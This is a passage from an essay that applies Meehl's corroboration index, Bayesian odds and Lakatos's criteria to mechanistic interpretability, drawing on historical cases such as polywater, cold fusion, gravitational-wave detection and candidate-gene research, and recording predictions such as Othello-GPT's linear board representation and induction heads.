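The repairer also has to decide what to repair. Meehl (2003), a handout for a talk, breaks up the added assumptions that earlier stood together under the letter A. Suppose a researcher switches off a "dogs" latent in an SAE and predicts that the language model will stop writing about dogs, but it carries on. The failure could lie in any of these places:

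- the theory itself, that networks compute with features people can find;
- an auxiliary theory, that training for sparsity recovers those features;
- the assumption that all else stayed equal, when another part of the network may have taken over the job;
- the instrument, such as software that did not really switch the latent off;
- the particular conditions, such as the wrong layer of the network.

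Each possible cause of a failed prediction calls for a different further experiment. A researcher who blames one of them makes a new, testable claim. As with Vulcan, the revision is ad hoc unless an experiment confirms that claim.

### Meehl's index, with invented numbers

Meehl turned his preference for risk into a score. His corroboration index is the product of two factors, which Hogarty, in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, describes as the precision of the theory's prediction and the closeness of the data to it. The calculation starts from the *Spielraum*, a German word for leeway that Meehl used for the range of results that were plausible before anyone consulted the theory. Write S for the width of that range, I for the width of the interval the theory allows, and D for the distance by which the result missed that interval, which is zero if the result fell inside.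 Then:

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

In an invented example, a theory describes the circuit that a language model uses for arithmetic. Before the experiment, people who know nothing about the theory think that deleting the circuit's components could lower the model's accuracy by anything from 0 to 80 percentage points, so S is 80. The table shows the scores for a precise prediction and a vague one.

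| Invented prediction | Invented result | Precision, 1 − I/S | Closeness, 1 − D/S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by 40 to 44 points | Falls by 48 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy falls by at least 10 points | Falls by 48 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy falls by 40 to 44 points | Falls by 4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The precise prediction was slightly wrong but still scores about seven times as high as the vague prediction that came true. This is what Meehl wanted, because almost any theory could have passed the vague test.

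The last row shows a weakness in the index, which gives a precise but badly wrong prediction four times the score of a vague but correct one. An appraiser should first record whether the prediction came true, and then use the index only to compare successes and near misses. The score also depends on the *Spielraum*, which the appraiser chooses. A wider *Spielraum* raises both factors, so a generous appraiser can make any theory look better.

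### What a success is worth

The index contains no rival theory. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, brings one in. In terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability of the result if the rival is true)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives the arithmetic theory a probability of 0.2 and its only rival 0.8, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true, and the result occurs.

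A theory that starts with a probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25 against its rival. If the observed result had a probability of 0.9 under the theory and 0.5 under the rival, as with a prediction of direction only, the evidence multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The odds rise to 0.45, and the theory's probability rises to 0.31. If the result had a probability of only 0.05 under the rival, the evidence multiplies the odds by 18, which raises them to 4.5 and the theory's probability to 0.82.

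About five independent successes of the weaker sort provide as much evidence as one of the stronger sort, because 1.8⁵ is roughly 19. Five experiments with the same SAE on the same model probably aren't independent, since one flaw in the SAE could produce all five results.

The same numbers illustrate Meehl's "money in the bank". Suppose the theory's next prediction fails, and the theory had given that prediction a probability of 0.9 while the rival gave it 0.5. The failure multiplies the theory's odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If the theory has the risky success behind it, its probability drops from 0.82 to 0.47, and it is still worth repairing. If it has only the safe success, its probability drops from 0.31 to 0.08.

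A theory can be fitted to a known fact without gaining any support from it. Suppose a theory has an adjustable parameter that lets it produce any of twenty results, all equally plausible beforehand. Once somebody has set the parameter to fit the observed result, the theory matches it perfectly, but before that it gave the result a probability of only 0.05. If a rival theory also gave it 0.05, the evidence multiplies the odds between them by 1, so the theory gains no support over its rival. Worrall's rule and Bayes's rule agree in this case, and neither depends on when anybody learned the fact.

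### Predictions, discoveries and forecasts

Interpretability researchers report three sorts of success that are easy to confuse. One is a prediction, derived from a theory, of what an experiment on a network will show. *Zoom In*'s claim that similar features form in different models is an example, because anyone can check it by training another model. Only this sort counts under Lakatos's test.

Surprising discoveries are valuable and may start a programme, but a theory can earn credit only for results it gave people reason to expect. In 2017 a team that had trained a network to predict text unexpectedly found a single neuron that tracked whether the writing was positive or negative. If the network really uses that neuron to detect sentiment, removing it should damage the network's ability to do so, and a theory could earn credit for predicting that damage. *Towards falsifiable interpretability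 research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Donnelly and Roegiest tried this in 2019 and that the removal had minimal effect.

A forecast about the field, such as Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, concerns what researchers will achieve. It can fail because money ran out even though the theory was right, or succeed because engineers found a method that doesn't depend on the theory. Forecasts matter to anyone deciding how long to wait for results, but they belong in a separate list from novel predictions.

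### Leavitt and Morcos's ladder

Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote their paper because they thought interpretability relied too much on intuition. They were especially concerned about vivid pictures, which make people feel they understand a network whether or not the pictures are faithful to it. Their main example was the heat maps of input attribution. A 2018 study found that several popular methods produced nearly the same maps after a trained network's weights were replaced with random ones. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about a network, and people liked the maps because people notice edges too.

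Their remedy was to test hypotheses that can fail, to measure instead of inspecting examples by eye, to compare every result with a baseline, and, where a method is supposed to help people, to run experiments on people. They showed what they meant by improving one hypothesis in four steps:

- **Very weak:** neurons that respond to particular features are the "foundation" of how a network works. Nobody can say what would count against this.
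- **Weak:** if such neurons are important, researchers should find some. This could fail, but some might turn up by chance, or exist without mattering.
- **Average:** if such neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** removing a curve neuron should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to how selectively the neuron responds to them. If networks instead spread the feature over many neurons, removing the corresponding direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

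The step from "average" to "strong" matters most to the appraiser. The average hypothesis predicts only a direction, which a worthless theory has a fair chance of getting right. The strong one predicts a pattern of damage and is paired with a rival that predicts a different pattern, so the result can favour one over the other. It still doesn't predict a number, which Meehl would have wanted.

Leavitt and Morcos also claim that the strong version separates whether selective neurons are necessary from whether they are sufficient. This seems too generous, because both proposed experiments remove something, and a page earlier they say that removing neurons can't show sufficiency. Removal can't even show that a network needed to learn selective neurons, since training had already built the network around them. In another study, they tested whether networks need to learn them by penalizing selectivity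 during training. The networks worked about as well without selectivity, and sometimes better.

Their standard comes from Popper, whom they quote at the start of the paper, and it applies to one hypothesis at a time. It can identify a badly framed claim before anyone runs the experiment. Lakatos asked what researchers may reasonably do after a well-framed claim fails, and answering that requires a record of many claims over several years.

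### The record sheet

Such a record needs six entries for each claim:

1. **Claim.** What the theory says an experiment on a network will show, with a number if it gives one.
2. **Date written down.** When a researcher first published it. If the appraiser has worked the claim out from the theory afterwards, the entry should say "reconstructed", because hindsight may have shaped it.
3. **Rival's expectation.** What someone who rejected the theory would have predicted, with a rough probability if possible.
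4. **Test.** What researchers did, and how they measured the outcome.
5. **Outcome.** Confirmed, failed, mixed or untested.
6. **Kind of novelty.** Temporal, theoretical, use, or none, with every kind that applies.

When people record predictions, they most often leave out what the rival theory predicts, and a tally of successes and failures means little without it. Meehl similarly complained that reviews of the psychological literature were "well-nigh uninterpretable" when the theories were weak and predicted only that two things would be correlated.

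The fourth entry mentions measurement because a test can be circular. In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) consider theories that predict a person's experience from brain activity. To test such a theory, experimenters need a separate way to learn what the person experienced, usually by asking. Kleiner and Hoel show that if what they learn this way depends strictly on the theory's prediction, nothing can refute the theory. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake if she claims that a latent represents dogs and then uses the latent to decide which texts are about dogs. She needs human labels or another measure that doesn't involve the latent. Kleiner and Hoel also describe a good model for the second entry, a worldwide project in which researchers registered the predictions of two leading theories of consciousness before running the experiments.

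Filled in for two of Einstein's predictions and for the sentiment neuron, the sheet looks like this:

| Claim | Date written down | Rival's expectation | Test | Outcome | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's perihelion moves 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory implies | November 1915 | No extra movement, unless unseen matter is pulling on Mercury | Comparison with existing observations | Confirmed | Theoretical, use |
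| The sun bends starlight passing its edge by about 1.75 seconds of arc | November 1915 | Half as much, or none | Photographs of stars during the 1919 eclipse | Confirmed | Temporal, theoretical, use |
| Removing the sentiment neuron badly damages the network's detection of sentiment | Reconstructed from the 2017 discovery | Little damage, because many neurons carry the information | Removal of the neuron, 2019 | Failed | Temporal, theoretical, use |

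The last row records a prediction that was novel in every sense but proved false. Lakatos would count it as theoretical progress without empirical progress. The prediction is also a reconstruction, and the people who found the neuron might reasonably object that they never committed to it.

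## Checking the criteria on fields whose fate is known

The record sheet covers single claims. Before anyone uses such records to judge an active field, it makes sense to test the criteria on fields whose outcome is known. Polywater and cold fusion collapsed, while gravitational-wave detection and psychiatric genetics recovered from equally embarrassing errors.

Anyone who knows how a field's story ended can find warning signs in it, so each score below uses only what people could have known by a cut-off date, when the main correction appeared. The score records which new predictions the field's hard core had led to, whether any had come true, and how supporters answered the correction. Except for the 1974 verdict on IQ research, the verdicts based on Lakatos's definitions are new to this report.

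### Polywater

In 1962 the Soviet chemist N. N. Fedyakin reported that water condensed inside very thin glass tubes was not ordinary water. Boris Derjaguin, a physical chemist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, joined him. According to Rousseau's *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992), they put freshly drawn tubes in air almost saturated with water vapour, waited a few days for liquid to collect, and let the ordinary water evaporate. This left a substance like petroleum jelly that froze at about −50 °C and boiled at about 300 °C.

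In 1969 the American chemists Ellis Lippincott and Robert Stromberg published the infrared spectrum of polywater. A substance's infrared spectrum is the pattern of infrared light it absorbs, which depends on how its atoms vibrate. The spectrum looked nothing like that of water, and they proposed that the molecules had linked into a polymer, which is where the name comes from. A month earlier, according to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, a team that included Lippincott had ruled out "casual contamination".

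Other laboratories could easily reproduce polywater, so it passed the test that many people would think of first. But anyone who followed the Soviet recipe also reproduced its impurities. Slate (2013) describes an American chemist who followed the recipe, collected a gram or two over several months, and confirmed the odd density, viscosity and freezing point. *Popular Science* printed instructions for growing it at home.

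Another Soviet scientist, V. L. Talrose, had analysed 25 of Derjaguin's samples years before and found fatty substances in amounts comparable to the polywater itself. Derjaguin answered that only those 25 samples were contaminated. Rousseau, then working on polywater in California, pointed a laser at some and it turned into black char. After moving to Bell Telephone Laboratories, he found up to 60 per cent sodium, 15 per cent chlorine and 15 per cent sulphate in his samples. Polywater's supporters accepted this and replied that their own samples were clean.

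Rousseau then tested polywater made from heavy water. Supporters believed that polywater's infrared spectrum came from vibrating bonds between oxygen and hydrogen. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with about twice the mass, and heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so the spectrum should have changed, but it stayed the same. Rousseau also measured sweat wrung from his T-shirt after a game of handball, and its spectrum was strikingly similar to polywater's. Sweat can't explain every case, since London South Bank University notes that some samples contained only dissolved silica.

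The cut-off is January 1971, soon after these results. By then the theory had made at least three new predictions: that polywater would survive purification, that chemists could make it in quantity, and that heavy water would change its spectrum. The heavy-water prediction had failed. That month, Science News' *By the sweat of their brow* reported that supporters kept failing to produce convincingly large amounts. Derjaguin insisted that the strange properties remained after he removed the contaminants, as Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported, but his critics were not convinced.

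His replies had some content, as Lakatos required, because others could check a claim like "Our samples are clean." But nobody confirmed the replies, which made them ad hoc, and on that basis polywater research was degenerating in January 1971. Langmuir's list fits less well, because polywater's reported properties were dramatic rather than faint, although the world's whole supply would hardly have filled a small glass.

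After his experience with polywater, Rousseau revised Langmuir's list. He condensed the six symptoms into two, an effect at the limit of detection and a readiness to disregard established theory. He then added a third, which he considers the most important: researchers avoid the experiment that could settle the matter, and reject the result when someone else does it. The heavy-water test was such an experiment. Supporters also ignored the theoretical objection that if polywater formed so readily and was so stable, it is hard to see why the oceans had not already turned into it.

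Publications on polywater stayed nearly level from 1970 to 1971 before falling. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 132 items in 1970 and 129 in 1971, then 56, 13 and 5 in the following years. In 1973 Derjaguin agreed with his opponents that impurities explained all of polywater's anomalous properties, according to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973).

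### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, but it normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei repel each other. Pons and Fleischmann passed an electric current through heavy water so that deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than a chemical reaction could supply.

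Physicists could check part of this claim with a calculation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the known way, they release a neutron about half the time and about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average. One watt of heat would therefore take about 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second and release more than 8 × 10¹¹ neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed nearby for an hour. Nobody measured anything close to that many neutrons. According to *Controversy in Chemistry*, Rousseau gave this mismatch particular weight when he argued that cold fusion showed all three of his characteristics.

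Teams at MIT, Caltech and Britain's Harwell laboratory searched hard and found nothing. Supporters concluded that the failed experiments had left some important condition uncontrolled.

By the end of 1989 the cold fusion programme had made the kind of bold prediction Lakatos wanted, and other laboratories had failed to confirm it. Blaming those failures on an unnamed missing condition adds nothing that anyone can check. Some supporters did name a condition, that the palladium must hold a very high proportion of deuterium, which made their defence testable. But no confirmed result supported it, so the verdict is again degenerating. Yet Ackermann counted 246 publications in 1989, 320 in 1990 and still 20 in 2001, so someone who judged the field by its output in 1990 would have thought it was thriving.

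Google later spent about $10 million on a new search for cold fusion (*Google funds cold fusion research*), which involved about 30 researchers (University of British Columbia, *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion*, 2019). The team suspected that scientists had dismissed the subject too early. They heated metal powders in hydrogen in 420 tests and found no excess heat. They bombarded palladium with deuterium ions and found no tritium, a by-product that some physicists had reported in the 1990s. They also tried to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters thought necessary, but could not make stable samples.

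*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reported that the team's work had "yet to yield any evidence" of the effect. The team could not make samples heavily loaded with hydrogen, so supporters can still say that nobody has properly tested that condition. The team did learn new things about metals packed with hydrogen, but these findings don't count in favor of cold fusion because its hard core didn't predict them.

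### Weber's bars and LIGO

General relativity implies that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space as they pass. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, fitted with sensors, and expected a passing wave to make them vibrate. Heat and other disturbances also make a cylinder vibrate, so he looked for moments when one in Maryland and another near Chicago did so together. In 1969 he announced finding more of these coincidences than chance could explain.

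If the waves came from the centre of the galaxy, as Weber believed, the galaxy would have been losing mass far faster than astronomers thought possible. Groups at Bell Laboratories and IBM, and in Moscow, Glasgow and Munich, built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber then reported coincidences between his detector and one in Rochester, New York. But one laboratory had recorded local time and the other Greenwich time, so the events he had matched were about four hours apart.

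By 1975 most physicists had rejected Weber's results, so that year is the cut-off. The verdict depends on which claim counts as the hard core, as it did for feature splitting. If the core is that Weber's bars were detecting gravitational waves, the programme was degenerating. It also had several of Langmuir's symptoms, since the effect emerged only from statistics on noisy data and Weber had an answer to every objection. He defended his results until he died in 2000.

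If the core is that gravitational waves exist and physicists can detect them, the programme had a clear new prediction but no confirmed detection. Lakatos would have called it theoretically progressive and waited for a detection. It also had what Meehl called "money in the bank", since general relativity had already accounted for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two dense stars in a tight orbit. Theorists calculated that if the pair was losing energy to gravitational waves, its orbital period should shrink by about 76 millionths of a second a year. Taylor's team reported at the end of 1978 that it was shrinking at about that rate.

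Weber's successors built a different kind of instrument, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). At each of its two sites, in Washington State and Louisiana, laser beams measure tiny changes in the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting a wave, and the team published that result. In 2010 a few members secretly added a false signal to the data to see whether their colleagues would find it. The colleagues found it and had drafted a paper before they learned that the signal was false.

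On 14 September 2015 both LIGO sites recorded the same signal within seven thousandths of a second. To work out how often chance could produce such a match, the team shifted one site's record against the other's by more than the time a wave needs to travel between them, so any matches in the shifted data had to be accidental. They estimated that noise would produce a match this strong less than once in 203,000 years. Weber had used an early version of this check, but with far weaker signals.

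The signal came from two black holes merging. In August 2017 LIGO and Virgo, its European counterpart, detected a merger of two neutron stars. Satellites picked up a burst of gamma rays about two seconds later. Astronomers used the detectors' data to work out roughly where to point their telescopes, and they found the glow from the merger. Nobody could have predicted that glow from Weber's data.

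### From candidate genes to genome-wide studies

Depression runs in families, and twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37 per cent of the variation in risk. In the 1990s researchers could afford to test only a few genetic variants, so they chose genes with a plausible role. They favoured a variant near the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that some antidepressants act on. The early studies were promising, but other teams often could not replicate their results.

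The programme's supporters then revised the belt in two ways. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that the "short" version of the variant mattered mainly in people who had lived through stressful events. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Others suggested that different variants in the same genes were responsible. Both revisions added new, testable claims, so Lakatos's test gave no reason to object to them in 2003.

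Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested these claims on samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They chose the 18 genes most studied for links to depression and registered their main analyses in advance. A review of 103 earlier studies of genes and environment had found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest single variant known in 2018 raised the odds of depression by only about 4 per cent, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The earlier studies were typically about a hundred times too small to do so, yet 65 per cent of them had reported positive results.

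Supporters had already explained why large studies failed to find their effects, and Border and colleagues addressed these explanations:

- Large studies left out the kind of variant that mattered most. They included it.
- Large studies ignored people's circumstances. They tested childhood trauma, adult trauma and poverty, and found no interaction with any of the main variants.
- Large studies set too strict a threshold. They used one about 60,000 times easier to pass than the usual standard. One variant passed, with an effect so small that it would take over 100,000 people to detect reliably.
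- Large studies measured depression badly. They simulated a study in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, and showed that it would still almost certainly have detected effects of the size that small studies could find.

As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Matthew Keller, one of the researchers, compared the field to the emperor's new clothes. He said that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, while researchers in psychology and other fields kept publishing.

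Psychiatric genetics had meanwhile moved to genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the whole genome without guessing which genes matter. If researchers run a million independent tests and accept any result with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, they should expect about 50,000 false hits. So they divide 0.05 by a million and require a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸. They also check hits in new samples.

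Genetic studies succeeded first with schizophrenia. *Mood Stabilizers in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review, describes a 2009 study of 64 patients and 74 controls that reported six genes using a looser statistical threshold. In 2011 a consortium found five new loci, or places in the genome, using a first sample of 21,856 people and a second of 29,839. By 2014 it had data from around 37,000 people with schizophrenia. Tansey, Owen and O'Donovan (2014), in *Schizophrenia Genetics*, credit the progress to better technology and to research groups that agreed to share raw data. Yue, Yu and Zhang (2017), in *Progress in genome-wide association studies of schizophrenia in Han Chinese populations*, report that researchers have since replicated several of the loci in China.

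Genetic studies of depression took longer to succeed. In 2013 a genome-wide study with about 9,000 patients found no variants that met the threshold for significance. Researchers answered that they needed bigger samples. This followed from a theory that many variants each have a tiny effect, which predicted that larger samples would reveal more loci, though a sceptic could have called the answer an excuse. In 2018 a study with 135,458 patients found 44 loci.

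So at the 2019 cut-off, the candidate-gene programme was degenerating and the genome-wide programme was progressive. Border and colleagues had also checked 16 of the strongest genome-wide hits in a separate sample. Three passed, which was within the range of two to seven that Border and colleagues had expected given how small the effects were.

The trend continued in *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), in which a working group of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without it. The group found associations at 635 loci, 293 of them new. It also used a genetic score to predict who had depression in samples it had held back. Among people of European ancestry, those in the top tenth for genetic risk had almost five times the odds of depression that those in the bottom tenth had, although the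 score explained only 5.8 per cent of the variation in risk. The score did not predict depression at all in the largest sample of people with African ancestry.

The strongest gene in the 2025 study, the dopamine receptor gene *DRD2*, was one of the original 18. About 8 per cent of the genes tested had some association, so 18 genes picked at random would probably include one or two. But the chance that they would include the strongest is only about one in a thousand, so the candidate-gene researchers may deserve some credit. However, one method rated a neighbouring gene just as likely to be responsible, so it is unclear whether *DRD2* is the right gene.

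### What the two recoveries have in common

In gravitational-wave physics and psychiatric genetics, the hard core survived because it did not depend on the method that failed. Physicists had reasons to believe in gravitational waves before Weber built his detectors, and twin studies gave geneticists reasons to believe in inherited risk whether or not the serotonin gene findings held up. In polywater and cold fusion, the reported effect was itself the hard core, so it had no such independent support.

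Both fields that recovered then adopted a stricter standard of detection. LIGO's team measured how often noise alone could look like a signal and tested their colleagues with a fake one. Geneticists adopted a much lower p-value threshold and checked hits in new samples. Both fields went on to make confirmed findings, including some that the old methods could not have produced.

An appraiser can see the first two of these changes soon after a correction, but may have to wait much longer for the third. LIGO's first detection came forty years after physicists rejected Weber's claims. In the meantime, supporters in all four fields asked for purer samples, the right palladium, quieter detectors or more patients. In the two fields that recovered, researchers could specify how much improvement they needed. Relativists could calculate how faint a wave from merging stars would be, and hence how sensitive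 a detector had to be. Geneticists could calculate how many patients they needed to detect an effect of a given size. A request with a specific number is also a prediction, because people can meet it and see whether the result appears.

This sign is fallible. Supporters of cold fusion eventually specified how much deuterium the palladium must hold, but this has not led to progress so far. Still, an appraiser can look for such a number before the field's fate is known.

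### A verdict that went wrong

In 1974 Peter Urbach, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applied Lakatos's criteria to research on IQ, with Lakatos's help. Some researchers explained differences in average IQ between groups by environment, and others by heredity. Urbach concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditarian one.

Thirteen years later James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that average IQ scores had risen steeply from one generation to the next in many countries. Dutch men gained about 20 points on the same test between 1952 and 1982. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the later test-takers were largely the children and grandchildren of the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method and says the environmental programme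 took the lead.

That last claim is a little generous. The environmental programme allowed for large gains between generations, but nobody had used it to predict them, and the Flynn effect doesn't show why two groups living at the same time have different averages. It does show that environments can produce differences as large as those in dispute, which supporters of the hereditary view had doubted. The hereditary programme lost its advantage because it couldn't explain the Flynn effect.

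Some of the evidence that average IQ scores were rising already existed in 1974. When publishers revise an IQ test, they reset the average to 100. People who take both the old and new versions usually score higher on the old one, which means that the average has risen since the old one appeared. Urbach could have found such comparisons in test manuals, but he was looking at the two sides' predictions. An appraisal that covers only the rivals' predictions can therefore miss a decisive fact that neither side has looked for.

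Lakatos allowed for such reversals, and Paul Feyerabend argued that the criteria therefore could not guide anyone's decisions. Urbach's mistake gives a more practical reason for caution. He compared two programmes at one moment, and thirteen years later his verdict no longer held.

### What a handful of cases can show

Someone who already knew the outcomes chose and scored these cases. The cut-off dates help, but they can't remove the temptation to notice the evidence that turned out to matter. Only two of the verdicts were published before the outcome was settled. Urbach's was wrong, and Rousseau's 1992 judgement of cold fusion has held up so far, though most physicists already agreed with him.

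Under Worrall's rule, a case used to devise a test can't also support it. Langmuir gave his talk in 1953, before polywater, cold fusion, Weber's claims or candidate genes, so he could not have fitted his list to any of them. The list did reasonably well on the first three. Rousseau had polywater in mind when he revised the list, so polywater can't support his version. Lakatos died in 1974, and his definitions were not based on cold fusion or genetics. But general relativity was one of his favourite examples, so the success of gravitational-wave physics is less independent as evidence for his definitions than it looks.

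The selection also leaves out fields that faded without a dramatic refutation, and these may be the most common kind. The chemist Henry Bauer argues in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct* that researchers on N-rays, polywater and cold fusion worked in ways that observers could not clearly distinguish from revolutionary science. The publication counts partly support him. Ackermann notes that a boom in papers after an exciting discovery can end in a lasting speciality or in nothing. John and Fritsche (2013) paired cold fusion with fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules whose discovery in 1985 started a new research area.

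Two more cases would fit the list. In 2009 brain-imaging researchers found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon when they did not correct for making thousands of comparisons, and their field has since tightened its statistics. Ego depletion is the idea that using willpower leaves people with less of it. When 23 laboratories tested it together on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

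A few cases can refute a universal rule. Polywater shows that an effect can replicate easily and still be an artefact. LIGO shows that a field can go decades without a detection and still be sound, and Weber shows that a field can be sound while its most famous member refuses to admit a mistake. The cases can't show how often the criteria misjudge a field. To measure that, somebody would have to list every field that suffered a major correction in a given period, have people score each one without knowing what happened next, and compare the scores with the outcomes. Nobody seems to have done this.

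| Field and cut-off | New predictions by then | Answer to the correction | Verdict at the cut-off | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater, January 1971 | Survives purification, can be made in bulk, spectrum changes with heavy water; none confirmed | "Our samples are clean" | Degenerating | Derjaguin conceded in 1973; papers stopped after 1974 |
| Cold fusion, end of 1989 | Fusion heat at room temperature; not confirmed | Some condition was missing | Degenerating | No evidence in the 2019 search |
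| Weber's bars, 1975 | Other detectors will find the same pulses; failed | Weber disputed the critics' methods | Degenerating | Nobody has confirmed his results |
| Gravitational-wave detection, 1975 | Waves of calculable strength, shrinking star orbits; not yet tested | Physicists dropped Weber's results and planned better detectors | Theoretically progressive, with nothing confirmed | Orbit confirmed in 1978, first detection in 2015 |
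| Candidate genes for depression, 2019 | Large effects, strongest under stress; failed | Poor measurement, wrong variants, too strict a threshold | Degenerating | *DRD2* returned as the strongest gene in 2025 |
| Genome-wide studies of depression, 2019 | More hits in larger samples; confirmed | Geneticists had already adopted a stricter threshold | Progressive | 635 loci by 2025 |
| Environmental explanation of IQ differences, 1974 | Too few successes, in Urbach's judgement | Not applicable | Degenerating, according to Urbach | The Flynn effect reversed the standing in 1987 |

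## Recording the predictions interpretability has made and how they fared

The outcome is known for most of the fields above but not yet for mechanistic interpretability, so an appraiser has to compile its record claim by claim.

The date of each prediction needs the most care to record, because interpretability papers usually publish a claim together with its test, and readers often can't tell which came first. Researchers may have predicted the result, borrowed an idea from another field and tried it on a network, or found the result and explained it afterwards. The cases below are among the strongest available, so the selection favours the field.

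### A board game that seemed to refute the linear code

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any enemy discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or a view of the board. Its top guess was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening, and its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

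Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, against about 26 per cent on an untrained network. When they altered the activations until this probe's output was a different board, the model's next moves fitted the new board.

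This result counted against the claim that features are directions, because the model apparently used a board that no simple direction could reveal. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote that a truly non-linear code would have undermined many of his beliefs and made him notably more pessimistic about the field. He still guessed that the model had a linear code for some simpler features, and that the non-linear probe was computing the board from those. According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Chris Olah had independently put the same prediction on record in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who expected a non-linear code. Olah's prediction seems to have come before the test, but Nanda's account is second-hand and there is no public document to check it against.

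Nanda found the answer in about 20 hours of work, after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", and these probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached only about 75 per cent, because the code for a black disc reverses with every turn. The researchers changed a disc's owner by adding a direction to the activations. Over 1,000 test positions, the model's predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

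This is the field's cleanest success. The linear hypothesis was older than the Othello model, and linear probes had already failed on that model. Wattenberg had defended the rival view, and he co-wrote the paper that showed his expectation was wrong.

However, the prediction didn't specify which features would be linear, a loophole that Nanda and colleagues discuss themselves. A neuron that stores the square of a distance is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for distance squared, so whether a code is linear can depend on what the researcher calls the feature. If researchers could always rename the feature until a linear probe worked, the hypothesis could never fail. Here the edits make the result convincing, because editing along a mislabelled direction would have been unlikely to produce the right moves.

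A second expectation did fail. If the model works out the board and then the legal moves, the board should appear in earlier layers than the moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared first. Nanda and colleagues proposed that several circuits run in parallel, and tested whether editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game. It did, averaging 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. This supports their claim that the board still matters, but doesn't identify the other circuits.

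Later work has extended the result and complicated it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board in a one-layer model, but that model did not use it to choose its moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) found evidence that the original model computes the board from many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Nobody has found a single compact algorithm, which weakens the hope that every circuit will be as easy to understand as the board representation.

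### Induction heads in small models and large ones

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic took apart language models with only two layers and discovered induction heads, which they had not predicted. Researchers now find these heads with a score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one version, in which a model reads a sequence of 1,000 common tokens (words or pieces of words) twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, the score measures how much attention the head pays to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average over the sequence is close to 1 for a perfect induction head.

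Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it, which they measured by how much lower the model's error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

The causal evidence covered only small models. In a model built entirely from attention heads, the effects of the heads nearly add up, so researchers can remove a head and measure its contribution. Larger models also contain layers that process each position separately, and these mix the heads' effects in complicated ways. For those models the evidence was mostly correlational, such as the sudden improvement in in-context learning when induction heads form during training.

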